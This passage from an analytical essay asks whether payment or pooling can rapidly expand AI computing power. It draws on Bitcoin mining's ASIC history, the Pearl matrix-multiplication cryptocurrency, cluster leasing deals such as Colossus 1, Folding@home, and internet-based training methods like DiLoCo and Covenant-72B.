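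In a general slump, lenders would have no company like Meta to turn to. Those financing Anthropic's TPUs could stop lending after the racks already delivered, but a half-finished building earns no rent and is hard to sell. It may also have no guarantor. 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？* (2026) reports that at another Texas campus for Anthropic, which has $15 billion of debt, Google's backing starts only once the data centre is complete, so investors bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. Brill says lenders increasingly prefer completed projects and faster repayment, which makes money hardest to get before completion, when new capacity most needs it.

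Patel and Dean expect the chips from a failed boom to be worthless within three years, while the buildings and power equipment would last for decades. Ordinary computing needs less power and cooling than these sites provide, so many could stand empty for a while. The next company that needs computing power quickly might then find a finished shell with a working power connection, a better starting point than the closed appliance factory xAI used in Memphis.

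## Bitcoin mining as a test of what a reward can call forth

Suppliers and lenders hesitate largely because they are unsure whether anyone will still be paying in a few years. Bitcoin mining is a useful test because that doubt was much smaller. Bitcoin's software automatically pays anyone who contributes computing power, without contracts, customers or lenders. Between February 2013 and June 2014, the network's computing power grew about 4,000-fold. If a reward could make AI computing power grow at anything like that rate, the claim would be right.

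### How mining pays

Bitcoin is a digital currency. Its public record of payments grows by one batch of recent payments, called a block, roughly every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by guessing. A miner combines a summary of the block with an arbitrary number and runs the result twice through a function called SHA-256. The output, called a hash, is a number that looks random. If the hash falls below a threshold, the miner wins. If not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. When one hash in a million is low enough, winning takes a million attempts on average, and halving the threshold doubles that.

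The winner receives new bitcoins. The prize was 50 per block in 2009 and halves about every four years, so it is now 3.125. At 144 blocks a day, miners share 450 bitcoins, worth about $27 million at the late November 2026 price of roughly $60,000. Over time, each miner earns a share in proportion to the work done:

daily income = daily reward × (own hashes per second ÷ all miners' hashes per second)

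Every 2,016 blocks, the software moves the threshold to bring the average time per block back to ten minutes. In a recent case described in BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), miners finished 2,016 blocks in 13 days instead of 14. So on 27 November the software made winning a block 7.61% harder, which cut each machine's expected income in bitcoins by 7.08%.

If every miner ran twice as many machines, they would still share 450 bitcoins a day. Extra hashing makes the currency harder to attack, but a miner can earn more bitcoins only if other miners earn fewer.

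### From ordinary processors to custom chips

*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) traces mining through four kinds of hardware. Taylor is a computer scientist who also worked on the *ASIC Clouds* study. The table combines his figures with those in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018). One GH/s is a billion hashes per second.

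| Hardware | In use for mining from | Speed, GH/s | Power, W | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of Intel CPUs | 2009 | 0.13 | 310 | 2,385 |
| AMD 7970 GPU | September 2010 | 0.68 | 285 | 419 |
| Board with four FPGAs | June 2011 | 0.86 | 39 | 45 |
| ASICMiner chip, 130 nm | Early 2013 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| BitFury chip, 55 nm | Mid-2013 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Bitmain S9 machine, 16 nm | Mid-2015 | 13,500 | 1,323 | 0.1 |

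The dates are for each type of hardware, and some of the example products came out later. The power figures come from different tests, so the ratios are rough. For instance, Taylor puts the FPGAs' advantage over GPUs at no more than five times, while the table's figures give nine.

GPUs spread quickly because anyone who could assemble a PC could mine with them. Miners hung five of them over one cheap motherboard, then moved to warehouses when their homes couldn't supply enough power or cooling. FPGAs (the reprogrammable chips that Google had considered for its TPU) used less electricity, but a board cost $1,060, while a slightly slower GPU cost $450. The electricity savings took a year or two to cover the difference, and ASICs arrived before many owners had recovered it.

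### ASICMiner's seven months

In June 2012 Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, began taking orders for machines with custom chips. Three people in China founded ASICMiner a few weeks later, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from controlling the network. They planned to run their machines themselves and share the income with investors. Most of the dates below come from Taylor, and the information about the January tests comes from Bitcoin Magazine's *ASIC Mining Updates* (2013).

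| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Early July 2012 | Founders start ASICMiner |
| Early August | First chip layout ready, fundraising begins |
| 27 August | Share sale closes with about $160,000 |
| 22 September | Specifications final, tape-out soon after |
| 28 December | Company shows photographs of its chips |
| 3 January 2013 | Company reports that samples passed all tests |
| 31 January | Boards with 64 chips each ready |
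| 14 February | First machines mining |

ASICMiner thus took just over seven months from founding to working machines, half as long as Google needed for its first TPU. The first machines ran at about 2 TH/s (trillion hashes per second), when the whole network ran at around 25 TH/s. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *ASICMiner Starts Hashing* (2013), the rest of the first batch would bring the company to 12 TH/s, and a fab was already making a second batch with 50 TH/s of capacity, twice that of the whole network then. ASICMiner later supplied up to 30% of the network's hashing, according to AnandTech's *The Rush to Bitcoin ASICs*.

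One company spent about $150,000 in China to design a 130 nm mining chip and make a first small batch, according to its own figures, reported in a miner's blog post, *ASIC Development Costs are Lower Than You Think* (mrb, 2013). Khazraee and colleagues' later estimate of $561,000 assumed Californian salaries. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) stresses that Bitcoin users organised and financed this new industry themselves. A passage from that paper, quoted on the Bitcoin Wiki, contrasts their small budgets with the $100 million or more that chip projects were said to cost at the time.

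Another Chinese group, Avalon, delivered a machine even earlier. It funded the design by selling 300 machines in advance at about $1,300 each, and the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik received the first one on 30 January 2013. His machine earned around 15 bitcoins on its first day and paid for itself in nine days. By 25 March Avalon was charging $5,500 for a machine, and AnandTech reports that its third batch sold out within 15 minutes. As with Nvidia's chips, the supplier soon captured much of the reward by raising prices.

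### Butterfly Labs and the customers who paid first

Butterfly Labs had more money, more experience and a better manufacturing process, 65 nm. It took $250,000 in orders on the first day and promised that its machines would use one joule per billion hashes (mrb, 2012, *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*). But the chips drew four to eight times the expected power, and the company had to redesign all its machines. The smallest model needed two chips instead of one and used over six joules per billion hashes, hardly better than ASICMiner's chip, which was made on a much older process.

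Customers had expected deliveries in November 2012. The first machines shipped in April 2013, and the company did not clear its backlog until almost November. In September 2013 more than 20,000 customers were still waiting, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They had paid in full, so they carried the risk of the delay. A company representative said some machines had become as useful as a "room heater". A court shut the company down in September 2014, and a later FTC settlement barred it from taking advance payments for mining machines unless it could deliver within 30 days.

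ASICMiner's schedule was close to the best anyone managed, so it is a poor guide to the average. *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race* (mrb, 2013) lists six projects, of which only Avalon and ASICMiner had working machines by mid-February 2013. Butterfly Labs was late, bASIC had collapsed and was refunding its customers, and the other two had gone quiet.

Later competition didn't make the process much faster either. David Vorick, who ran the mining-chip company Obelisk, said in a 2019 talk that a streamlined project at 14 nm takes at least six months. His *ASIC design for mining* allows two to three months for a simple design and 75 to 100 days for the factory. ASICMiner had also waited about three months for its chips, so six years of much larger rewards had not shortened the time that wafers spend in a fab.

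### Why a month mattered so much

Miners rushed because a machine's income shrank as others joined. From 2009 to 2017, difficulty grew by an average factor of 1.137 every two weeks. At a steady bitcoin price, a machine that earned $100 in its first fortnight would earn $100 ÷ 1.137 = $88 in the second and $77 in the third. Over an unlimited life, it would earn

$100 × 1.137 ÷ (1.137 − 1) = $830

A quarter of a year has 6.5 fortnights. After that time the machine's income has fallen to 1 ÷ 1.137^6.5 = 43% of its starting level, and so have its remaining lifetime earnings. The other 57% came in the first quarter. The same calculation gives the cost of a late delivery, if everyone else's machines arrive on time:

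| Delay | Lifetime earnings lost |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 24% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 5 months | 75% |
| 1 year | 96% |

Butterfly Labs' first customers waited five months longer than promised. They probably lost more than 75% of the bitcoins they could have mined, because the network was growing much faster than average in 2013. The calculation also makes late machines look better than they were because it leaves out electricity, and owners switch a machine off once its income no longer covers its power bill.

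Buterin (2014), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, similarly estimated in *On Mining* that a week of shipping cost a miner 5 to 6% of a machine's revenue, because hashing power was doubling every three months. The loss from delay gave manufacturers a strong reason to run machines themselves instead of selling them. It also explains why ASICMiner chose an old process, since a mediocre chip in February was worth more than an excellent one in the summer.

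Accelerators lose value much more slowly than mining machines. Mining difficulty that grows by a factor of 1.137 every two weeks grows about 28-fold in a year, while the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If accelerator owners shared a fixed pot of money as miners do, a new chip would earn 24% of its lifetime income in its first three months, less than half the share for a mining machine.

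### When the growth slowed

The whole network made about 7 million hashes per second at its start in 2009. By July 2017 it had reached 6 EH/s (one EH/s is a million TH/s), about 850 billion times as many. In late November 2026 it was at 1,033 EH/s. The growth was very uneven:

| Period | Network at start and end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 to June 2014 | 25 to 100,000 TH/s | about 500× |
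| June 2014 to July 2017 | 0.1 to 6 EH/s | 3.8× |
| July 2017 to December 2024 | 6 to 796 EH/s | 1.9× |
| December 2024 to November 2026 | 796 to 1,033 EH/s | 1.15× |

The reward itself grew roughly 30-fold during the first period, the one that makes Bitcoin look like proof of the claim. Miners shared 3,600 bitcoins a day, worth about $70,000 at the end of January 2013 and $2.2 million in June 2014.

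Most of the 4,000-fold growth came from better chips. If GPUs like the AMD 7970 had done all the mining in February 2013, the network would have drawn about 10 megawatts. By June 2014, at the end of the boom, good mining chips used around one joule per billion hashes. That implies 100 megawatts for the whole network, only about as much as one building at Stargate Abilene. So electricity use grew perhaps tenfold, and hashes per unit of electricity about 400-fold.

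Growth in electricity use is a better guide to how fast miners could build sites. Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year by mid-2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). That is an average of 16 gigawatts, about 160 times the estimate for 2014, so electricity use grew roughly 1.7-fold a year for ten years. This growth is impressive for an industry with no central planner, but far too slow to support the claim.

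Large miners also ran into the limits that AI companies face. The Cambridge survey covered 49 firms with nearly half of the network's hashing power. Of these firms, 47% rated a shortage of places to install machines as a high or more severe constraint on growth, and 45% said the same of logistical problems such as chip shortages and late deliveries. One manufacturer, Bitmain, had 82% of the market for mining machines.

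The supply also shrinks when the reward falls. Difficulty peaked in October 2025 and was about 20% lower by mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). Difficulty then partly recovered, but the bitcoin price fell from about $81,000 to $60,000 between 29 October and 27 November. Hashing power in late November was about 8% lower than a year earlier, the first yearly fall since China banned mining in 2021, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). Owners had switched off some of their less efficient machines.

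### What "3.2 billion GPUs" means

Taylor describes the 2017 Bitcoin network as equivalent to 3.2 billion high-end GPUs, and Xie and colleagues repeat the figure. This is only the number of GPUs that would be needed to calculate SHA-256 hashes at the same rate, so it doesn't show that the mining reward produced more computing power than the whole AI industry has today.

About 440,000 of Bitmain's shoebox-sized S9 machines could have done all the Bitcoin hashing of July 2017, using 0.6 gigawatts. Doing it with GPUs would have taken 3.2 billion AMD 7970s and about 900 gigawatts, and nobody made anywhere near that many GPUs. The GPU figure is so large mostly because GPUs are much worse at hashing than chips that do nothing else.

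The number is also doubtful, because dividing 6 EH/s by the speed of an AMD 7970 gives almost 9 billion GPUs. Taylor may have used a faster GPU or an earlier figure for the network's hash rate.

The Bitcoin network's computing power was useless for AI. SHA-256, the function that miners compute, consists of 64 rounds of additions, bit shifts and simple logical operations in a fixed order. A mining chip has circuits for those operations and little else, so it can't multiply matrices. The network's current 1,033 EH/s therefore can't be converted into H100-equivalents, although a mining site's power connection may be useful to an AI company.

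### Which conditions hold for AI

ASICMiner could move so fast because mining chips are exceptionally easy to design. An engineer draws one hashing circuit and copies it, and Butterfly Labs' chip contained 16 copies. mrb points out that the chips are also easy to test, because one that finds solutions at the expected rate must be working. Vorick adds that a broken transistor might reduce a chip's output by a thirtieth instead of ruining the chip. AI accelerators share these advantages only partly. Their matrix circuits are repetitive too, but they also need memory controllers, fast links and a compiler.

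Makers of mining chips could also use old factories. ASICMiner's 130 nm chip was about 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28 nm GPU, so the company didn't have to compete for wafers made on the newest processes. This is very hard to repeat with AI, because a new chip would have to compete with dedicated chips already made on an advanced process.

The first orders for Bitcoin mining chips needed hardly any spare factory capacity. Avalon's first 300 machines contained about 90,000 chips of 16 square millimetres each, which would fit on 20 to 50 wafers, depending on the wafer size. TSMC sold around 400,000 of its 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. An AI company that wants to change the world's total AI computing power has to start with an order large enough to cause shortages.

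Mining chips differ most clearly from AI chips in memory. A miner needs only a few hundred bytes of data to begin searching, and its chips never have to exchange results with each other. According to Xie and colleagues, mining chips need no bandwidth between them and little or no built-in memory. Vorick says they also don't need an interposer, the part at the centre of the CoWoS shortage. AI chips need built-in memory, bandwidth between chips and an interposer.

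Custom chips reduced costs less for Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, than for Bitcoin, even though the payment works in the same way, because Litecoin's hashing function needs a lot of on-chip memory. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, a custom chip cut the total cost of ownership per hash by a factor of 1,057 for Bitcoin but only 155 for Litecoin. Designers of some other currencies have chosen functions that use more memory to make custom chips less worthwhile.

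Payment is the condition that comes closest to holding for AI. Bitcoin pays every working machine, though the dollar value of that payment isn't guaranteed. An AI company has to find customers, and its chips take years rather than nine days to pay for themselves. But in late 2026, customers are renting almost any accelerator they can get.

AI has an advantage over Bitcoin mining because more AI chips can do more paid work, while miners divide a fixed number of bitcoins, worth about $10 billion a year at the November price. The four largest cloud companies are expected to spend over a hundred times that amount in 2027. A supporter of the comparison could argue that if $160,000 and an online forum were enough to produce working chips in seven months, a trillion dollars should do far more. Established companies may also be overlooking cheap shortcuts, as they did in 2012. Huawei's accelerators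 use slower memory, which shows that designers can sometimes work around a bottleneck instead of waiting for it to clear.

This is a good argument for expecting surprises from new designs, but it doesn't show where another 4,000-fold gain would come from. Mining chips went from 130 nm to 16 nm in about two and a half years because other industries had already spent more than a decade developing those processes and building the fabs. Once mining chips had caught up with the newest process, further growth depended on new processes, factories and power connections. AI chips have already caught up, so the years after 2015 are a fairer comparison than 2013, and in those years mining grew more slowly than AI computing does now.

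### A mining reward for matrix multiplication

In 2026 a cryptocurrency called Pearl came much closer to testing the claim on AI hardware. Its miners multiply matrices instead of calculating SHA-256 hashes. According to *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which describes the method, miners can earn the reward on calculations they wanted to do anyway, with very little extra work. In principle, every GPU running a language model could also mine.

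Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, measured Pearl's mining network after the public release of its software in May. By the end of that month, the network had the computing power of about 320,000 GPUs and was drawing an estimated 112 megawatts. Most of the GPUs were consumer models. In a sample covering a fifth of the network, fewer than 4% of the machines appeared to have data-centre chips such as the H100.

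Basu found no sign that any of this computing did useful AI work. Pearl checks that a miner has multiplied the matrices correctly, but not whether the result is useful. Miners can therefore use random numbers, and random matrices earned rewards when Basu tried them. The most popular mining program also seems to use them, though the evidence is indirect because Basu inspected the program's text and memory use rather than its source code. Running a real language model while mining would cut mining speed by an estimated 10 to 30%.

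The reward still had a large effect on the rental market. On Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, the share of cheaper models in use rose from 57% to 94%, and their prices rose 38% in two weeks. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which fewer people used for Pearl, rose 15% over the same period. Basu therefore attributes 23 percentage points of the 38% increase to mining, assuming prices for both types of GPU would otherwise have followed the same trend.

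Profits fell almost as quickly. At the peak price on 28 May, mining brought in two to three times what it cost on every type of GPU Basu compared. At the June price, the whole network earned about $1.63 million a day and cost $1.54 million a day to run.

A chip takes about half a year to make, so nobody could have manufactured new GPUs in response in those few weeks. The miners used idle machines or outbid people who were already renting. A researcher who needed 100 hours a month on a cheap GPU now paid $21 instead of $15.

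## Redirecting and pooling machines that already exist

Pearl attracted about 320,000 GPUs within weeks because they already existed. They couldn't have trained a large AI model together, though, because each one worked alone and most were connected only through the internet. The amount of AI computing power that can work on one problem is therefore much smaller than the world's total.

A company that wants more computing power for one project can take over a cluster that already works as one system, or pool machines at separate sites. Taking over a cluster is faster.

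### How much there is to take over

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used another 15% or so. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might account for up to another 5%. These rough estimates add up to 35 to 50%, so the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, image generators, and the systems that choose which adverts and videos people see.

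If the five developers had taken over every other AI chip in the world, they would have had two to three times as much computing power. The world's stock grew by at least that factor in 2025, and the developers could make this gain only once. A single company such as OpenAI could increase its computing power by a larger factor this way.

Google could redirect machines most easily. It had around 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and Epoch AI's best guess is that its lab, Google DeepMind, used slightly less than half. Google could more than double DeepMind's share without buying more chips or trusting another company with its models. But it would have to take machines away from its cloud customers, including Anthropic, and shut down systems that earn its advertising income.

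### What Anthropic got from Colossus 1

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It needed machines immediately, and under the Colossus 1 deal SpaceX was to supply over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts within the month. By comparison, Amazon took 16 months to get the first computers running at New Carlisle.

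Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on computing in 2025. The news site ActuIA describes the contract as a 36-month commitment.

SpaceX could spare the site because it had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to a statement by Musk quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). It may also have been using its chips inefficiently. ActuIA puts utilisation at 11% for xAI's training of its Grok models, while Epoch AI usually assumes 30% for a large training run. A tenant who raised utilisation from 11% to 30% would get nearly three times as much work from the same chips, so redirection can sometimes increase the world's useful computing. However, Anthropic mainly wanted the chips to run its finished models, and the 11% figure for training is a poor guide to how efficiently the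 chips would do that.

Few clusters are available on such terms. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a comparison of companies that rent out GPUs, reported in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). A new customer has to wait for an existing customer's contract to end or pay that customer to leave early. Even a signed contract may not guarantee continued access. Musk reserved the right to take Colossus 1 back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide whether it had.

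Security rules out some of the remaining machines. A model's weights are its developer's most valuable property, and a thief who copies them has the whole model. After Nanos and colleagues published some of their findings from probing smaller cloud companies, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that such companies have "limited cybersecurity". A developer that rented from dozens of them would have to protect its weights at each one.

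How quickly a developer can move into an existing site also depends on its software. Anthropic already used Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so it could move into an Nvidia site quickly. A developer whose programs run only on Nvidia hardware would have to rewrite a lot of code before using New Carlisle, which Amazon has filled with Trainium chips.

### What a Bitcoin mine contributes

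A Bitcoin mine's most valuable asset for AI is its power connection. An American data centre waits four years on average for grid power, while a mine already has a working connection and land around it. Bitcoin mining drew about 16 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, roughly as much as the computers at all 96 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database in late 2026.

The machines and most of the building are nearly useless for AI. The mining company IREN gave its costs in a 2024 update cited in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). One EH/s of mining takes 15 megawatts and costs about $30 million:

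- Mining chips cost $18.9 million.
- Buildings and electrical equipment cost $11.3 million, or $750,000 per megawatt.

An AI data centre costs about $12 million per megawatt without its computers, 16 times as much as a Bitcoin mine. A mine therefore lacks most of what an AI company needs, including liquid cooling. TeraWulf, which began as a Bitcoin miner, borrowed about $8.5 million per megawatt for its Lake Mariner site, even though the site already had power. Converting a mine saves a lot of time but little money, and the new owner still has to find accelerators.

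### Folding@home's volunteers

In early 2020, Folding@home pooled a huge number of volunteers' computers without paying anyone. The project simulates how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. On 15 March it asked for help against the coronavirus. Ten days later it passed one exaFLOP/s, or a billion billion operations per second, according to Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral*.

IPS News reports that Folding@home grew from 30,000 volunteers in February to 400,000 in March, and that another 300,000 joined afterwards. When the network reached 1.5 exaFLOP/s, it had 4.6 million processor cores and 435,563 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus*. By 13 April it had reached 2.4 exaFLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. It therefore stayed above one exaFLOP/s for at least 19 days.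 Volunteers could leave at any time, so nobody could have counted on that speed for a project lasting months.

Folding@home's work was easy to divide. Each computer receives a small piece of a simulation, works on it alone, and sends back only the result, so a machine that is slow or drops out doesn't hold up the others. Even so, the project couldn't keep all its new volunteers busy, because it ran out of simulations to hand out and its servers struggled with results arriving at about 6 terabytes an hour, a figure its director gave in TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020).

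The peak was small by today's standards. Dividing 2.43 exaFLOP/s by the speed of an H100 gives about 1,230 H100-equivalents. This understates the peak a little, because protein simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI does, but even ten times as many H100-equivalents would be less than 5% of Colossus 1.

### Why training is harder to divide

In the usual method, called data parallelism, many copies of a model train together:

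1. Every copy starts a step with identical weights.
2. Each copy works through its own share of the examples and calculates how it would change the weights.
3. The copies exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, and the next step begins.

No copy can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so a slow connection holds up every chip. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the changes for one step fill about 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending them takes over seven hours at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, and about 27 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, a very good internet connection. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of one network port on a modern AI server, it takes 4 seconds.

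Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years over home connections. Each exchange would take about eight days.

Failures are a problem even inside one building. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, whereas home computers drop out permanently and without warning.

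### Exchanging changes less often

In 2023, researchers at Google published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, perhaps 500, before sharing the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes, update the shared model, and start again from the updated version.

The table continues the 200-gigabyte example, assuming that each step takes 10 seconds of computing and that the chips wait during each exchange.

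| Connection | Exchange | Computing, seconds | Waiting, seconds | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits/s | Every step | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 1 gigabit/s | Every step | 10 | 1,600 | 0.6% |
| 1 gigabit/s | Every 500 steps | 5,000 | 1,600 | 76% |
| 1 gigabit/s | Every 500 steps, compressed 100 times | 5,000 | 16 | 99.7% |

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the final model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, trained by eight workers over 100-megabit connections. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

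| Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.2 |

The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss at 500 steps, so the safe interval seems to depend heavily on the setup.

Adding sites also makes the model worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same, 10,000 sites would need about 6 times as much computation as one cluster to train an equally good model. This is a guess, because nobody has tested the method at anything near that scale.

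### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these runs with detailed results. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, and participants earned a cryptocurrency reward. Unlike Pearl, the system checked whether each contribution made the model better at predicting text.

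Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Compression made the exchange short. From every 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest to add to the next round. Each change sent took up 14 bits (two for its size and twelve for its position) instead of 32. Together, these steps shrank the data by a factor of 64 × 32/14 ≈ 146.

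The participants probably had better connections than the paper suggests. It gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at that download speed, receiving 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes.

Lidin and colleagues' batch sizes imply that the run took about 80 days and 260,000 GPU-hours, assuming eight chips per participant. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, the chips would cost about $1 million.

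On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model scored 67.1%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The internet-trained model did worse on some other tests. The two models used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Consilience, an earlier internet-trained model with 40 billion weights, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

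A large model also doesn't fit in a home computer's memory. Avraham and colleagues therefore split a model into seven stages, with each machine holding only one. The machines then have to pass intermediate results along for every piece of text. Uncompressed, these results would total 671 megabits each time and take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, so the system compresses them about 100-fold. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage average only 5% of their weights, and they continue training in the meantime.

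With this system, 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, in 40 days during May and June 2026. Most used consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, which processed 63% as much text as an H100 cluster with the same peak computing power would have. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, supplemented the volunteers' machines with its own, running the first and last stages on them and keeping some in every other stage.

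The next table compares these runs with two that used ordinary clusters. The Consilience and Covenant figures come from the rule that a training step needs about six operations per active weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the changes to its weights.

| Run | Machines | Training, FLOP | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributors, mostly with home GPUs | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.006% |
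| Consilience (2025) | Machines of approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 servers, typically with 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 792 GPUs in one cluster | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's own cluster | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford University. Its largest model trained on 11 Nvidia racks for about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the main training finished on 5 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing time through their foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Their donation supported nearly 90 times as much training as 330 contributors managed in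 40 days.

### Linking whole data centres

Large companies can avoid the internet by laying their own fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 workshop paper, treats this as a separate route from community training, and the two differ greatly in scale. Google split training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which also works out a much larger design.

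The design has 23 data centres near American gas plants with spare capacity. Together they draw 10 gigawatts, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre connect them. They train a model with 72 trillion weights, far larger than any known model, and finish a step about every 5 seconds. Each exchange has two parts:

- Light takes about 24 milliseconds to make the trip.
- At two bytes per weight, the changes come to 1.15 million gigabits. A connection of 6 million gigabits per second sends them in about 190 milliseconds.

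The total is about 0.22 seconds, which adds less than 5% to the training time even if the chips sit idle while they wait. The fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. Getting permits to lay cable across many states could be a bigger problem than the cost.

In 100 days this system could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. It would still need about 3.7 million GPUs. Linking sites helps a company that has the chips but can't find enough electricity in one place, so it doesn't help much in late 2026, when chips are scarcer than power.

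DiLoCo is also useful between data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes Google's version, in which sites no longer wait for each other. The team simulated breakdowns in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Eight loosely linked groups kept 88% of the system's capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The resulting models, with up to 9 billion weights, were about as good as normally trained ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a later test of a model with 12 billion weights, which used four American regions and connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

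The team also tried borrowing idle chips, for example at night. When twice as many chips were available for half of the work, the new method cut training time by 25%. Ordinary training was no faster, because adding and removing machines took too much time. The new method also worked with two generations of TPU in the same run, so a company could use its older chips too.

### Which pools could train a leading model

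Of these options, only linked data centres could plausibly match a leading training run soon, because their owners already have enough chips.

A network of rented servers could in principle match a frontier data centre, but it would need far more hardware than existing networks use. Epoch AI estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre achieved in late 2025. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply a speed of only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a gap of more than 4,000-fold. A network that rented thousands of times as many servers would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same scarce GPUs and use them less efficiently.

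Volunteers look even less likely to catch up. If Folding@home had sustained its peak for 100 days and spent it all on training, the total would have been 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training and 4% of Grok 4's. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading runs. At those rates, it calculated, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but it doubted that both trends would continue that long. The 2026 runs support that doubt, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used much less than either.

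Pearl is the best counterexample because it shows that payment can attract a thousand times as many machines as Pluralis did. But at Epoch AI's rate of loss, 320,000 separate copies of a model would need about 12 times as much computation as one cluster. Most of Pearl's GPUs would also have too little memory to hold a copy.

### Running finished models

Running a finished model needs far less coordination than training one. Each customer's question can be answered independently, so a company can put a complete copy of the model at every site and send each question to whichever site is free. Because the copies never exchange weights, a cluster in Memphis and another in Indiana are almost as useful as one cluster of their combined size, which is why Colossus 1 suited Anthropic so well.

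Each site needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Volunteers can split a copy between them, but every token then has to pass through several homes. BigScience's *Petals*, which splits models this way, produces up to 6 tokens per second for one user of Llama 2 70B. That is fast enough for a chat but very slow for an AI agent that writes thousands of tokens.

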